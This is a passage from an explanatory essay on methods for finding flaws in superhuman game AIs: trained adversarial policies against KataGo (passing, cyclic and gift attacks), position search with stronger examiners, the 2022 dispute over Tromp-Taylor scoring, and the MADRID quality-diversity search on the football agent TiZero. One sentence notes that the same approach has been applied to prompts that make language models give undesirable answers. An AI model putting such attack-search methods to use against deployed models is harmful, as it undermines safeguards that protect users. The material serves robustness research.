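David Wu argues that training gives an adversary little incentive to look for a second flaw once exploiting the first one wins games. It settles somewhat arbitrarily on one or two flaws and leaves the many others unexplored. The adversary is rewarded for winning, so one that already wins 97.3% of its games can gain at most 2.7 percentage points from learning another trick, and it would probably lose games while practising.

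The Go project's history supports this. The first adversary exploited passing, so the team stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves outside its completely secure territory. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network then exploited this defence by creating seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. KataGo should pass in a seki, but the defence forced it to play. In one position, KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points without the defence, but loses by 25.5 with it.

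Another training run, which started from a random network, produced the cyclic adversary. This adversary also beat the version of KataGo without the defence, so that network had both the passing flaw and the cyclic flaw, though each adversary had found only one of them. To find the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues had to start from an adversary that hadn't yet learned to capture loops.

A position search can find flaws in positions that an adversary has no reason to reach. In a Reddit thread that xutw21 started about the first adversary, Wu guessed that about once every two professional games, KataGo misses a major tactic that the players judged correctly, even when it searches with tens of thousands of visits. Wu suspects that the players sometimes reach positions that self-play would never have produced. An adversary might never reach these positions, because KataGo would have to choose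 the same moves as one of the professionals. A program that checked professional games one position at a time could find them. KataGo's mistakes in these positions matter to anyone who uses it to review games, even if it never loses a game because of them.

Position search also makes it easier to isolate the cause of a blunder. Researchers studying KataGo's network changed one stone to break a loop and watched the evaluation change. Zahavy and colleagues added and removed bishops in the Penrose position to see when Stockfish went wrong. Two complete games usually differ in too many ways for this kind of comparison.

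A trained adversary would almost certainly miss some of the most informative positions, such as Dennis's board and the Penrose position, because no opponent is likely to steer the engine towards them.

### The cost of the judge

In the two-stone policy attack on KataGo with 50 visits, Lan and colleagues used an examiner with 16 times as many visits. Based on the earlier figures, the examiner accounted for about 88% of all network evaluations, even though a filter had already removed most of the candidates.

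Searching for errors takes much longer at stronger settings. If KataGo searched ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move, an examiner using 16 times as many would need more than 16 hours per position. At 41,702 examiner searches per recorded game, each recorded game would take about 76 years. A more practical method is to collect errors at low visit counts and then test only those positions with more search. This would miss any error that appears only in a long search, such as in the endgame positions where Leela first chose the right move and then switched to a wrong one.

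The examiner would also have made KataGo's mistakes about cyclic groups, because 800 visits are far too few to correct them. Recorded games hardly ever contain large loops, and adding one or two stones inside settled territory won't create one. The added-stone search would therefore almost certainly have missed the cyclic weakness, however many recorded games it went through.

### What a trained adversary proves

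An adversary that wins repeatedly from an empty board shows that the flaw can be reached in real games and decides them. It can also learn with less compute by training against weak settings before it faces strong ones. The Go adversary first trained against early KataGo networks without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, initially 50% and later 75%, it moved on to a stronger network or a longer search. The attack it learned also worked against far higher visit counts than it had faced in training.

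Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but the later games took a lot of computation because KataGo's searches were long. A version with about half the training won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The method also works on other engines. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Timbers and colleagues separately trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 65% of its games when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Estimates of AlphaZero's strength at this setting range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

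The cyclic weakness is the best argument for training adversaries. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo for about three years, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Training an adversary exposed it without any hint about large loops, whereas a position search would have found it only if somebody had thought to include them.

### The 2022 dispute over passing

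An adversary needs no separate judge because the scoring rules determine who won, so people who reject the rules will also reject its wins. People did so when the first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, appeared in 2022. Its abstract reported a win rate of over 99% against KataGo without search and over 50% when KataGo used "enough search to be near-superhuman".

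*Pass attack*, a page of the project's website, explains how this adversary won. The adversary secured a small territory in one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and the stray stones kept the territory around them from counting for KataGo under Tromp-Taylor scoring. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points after its final move, when it was one move from losing by about 86.

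Many Go players objected that KataGo had won these games as humans score them. Lan and colleagues made the same objection in their paper, arguing that the dead stones should come off the board before scoring.

The adversary's developers replied that KataGo receives the rules as an input, that it had trained on this scoring system, and that they had turned off the options that make it pass early to suit human opponents. KataGo's version of the rules removes some dead stones automatically, but only from territory whose surrounding stones the opponent could never capture, even if their owner kept passing. The territory in the disputed games didn't meet this condition.

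This persuaded some of the critics. In xutw21's thread, Kellin Pelrine first argued that the attack exploited only the difference between the training rules and the test rules. After a long exchange about the definition, Pelrine accepted that the attack probably involved more than that, and later became one of the paper's authors. Another critic withdrew the claim that a difference in rules explained the result, in the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*.

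A short search stopped KataGo from passing, which is the best evidence that passing was a mistake. If KataGo had been playing correctly under different rules, it should have kept passing. But this also means the mistake hardly mattered in practice. When the team repeated its tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo with 8 visits if it predicted KataGo's search exactly, and 15% if it predicted only the policy network's moves. With 32 visits or more, KataGo was safe. The developers were right that KataGo had made a real mistake under the rules of the test, but, as their critics said, it showed little about KataGo as people normally use it.

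The scoring objection that Lan and colleagues raised applies only to the passing adversary. The cyclic adversary wins by capturing a large group, and captured stones leave the board under every set of rules.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* criticises the added-stone experiment in return. It argues that the altered game record requires KataGo to have chosen a pointless move, and that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could just make it resign. This is a good reason not to call the experiment a way of winning games, and Lan and colleagues concede that they couldn't steer an engine into their positions. The objection is weaker when the experiment is used to diagnose an engine's mistakes, because people ask engines to analyse positions in which somebody else chose the earlier moves.

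### MADRID and the search for varied failures

Position search can also get stuck on one flaw. DeepMind's puzzle generator at first produced the same puzzle over and over, and the boards that the genetic algorithm produced against Leela may have been close variants of one another. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) describe MADRID, a search method that builds in variety, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*. They tested it on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football.

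MADRID keeps what researchers call a quality-diversity archive, a grid in which each cell holds the worst failure found so far for one kind of situation. One side of the grid divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball starts. The other lists 51 reference players, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. This gives 8,160 cells. The search works as follows:

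1. Fill some of the cells with random placements of the ball and the players.
2. Pick a stored placement and shift everyone's position slightly.
3. Let the reference player and TiZero each play from there against TiZero, and compare their results.
4. Store the new placement if its cell is empty or if TiZero does worse than in the placement already there.

The measure of failure is

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

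where V is the average result for the first of the two players, with 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Each estimate averages four short runs.

This partly solves the problem of finding a judge, because the reference player only has to do better than the target from one particular position and can be weaker overall. On Dennis's Go board, for example, KataGo won 60% of the games as Black against itself, an average result of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A simple program that followed Dennis's rule and then captured the white group would average 1, so the regret would be 0.8.

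On random placements, TiZero did slightly better than the reference players. In about 90% of the placements that MADRID found, a weaker reference player did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried filling the archive with new random placements instead of altering stored ones. This did about as well at first but then fell behind, so building on earlier finds helped the search.

TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal for no apparent reason, shot from narrow angles, and failed to tackle opponents who ran slowly with the ball. An adversary trained only to win would probably have learned to exploit only one or two of these failures.

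MADRID doesn't show that a real match would ever reach these placements. Some failures may also be smaller than the archive indicates, because each cell keeps the highest of many estimates, and with only four runs, some estimates will be high by luck.

More basically, regret doesn't identify which side made the mistake. The slow runner succeeds because TiZero's defenders fail, not because TiZero would have chosen a bad move with the ball. In Go, an archive with the cyclic adversary as a reference player would give the empty board a regret of about 0.95, even though KataGo's first move isn't the problem. Anyone using regret to find blunders would still have to check individual moves.

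No one seems to have published such an archive for Go or chess positions, and the nearest work uses other games. *DEI* (2026) keeps an archive of small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) keeps a similar archive of decks for a card game. The card-game study found that separate parts of its archive often stored decks that behaved alike. MADRID could have the same problem, since one bad placement could fill the cells of many reference players. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), also applies the approach to prompts that make language models produce undesirable answers.

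The main difficulty in Go would be choosing the cells. An initial archive, based on Wu's description of cyclic fights, could sort positions by loop size (five ranges), the loop's eye (none, small or large), the status of the group inside (alive, dead or unsettled) and whether there is a ko, giving 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 cells. An adversary could then start its training games from the failures in each cell and gradually move the starting position back towards the empty board, which would show which failures an opponent can force.
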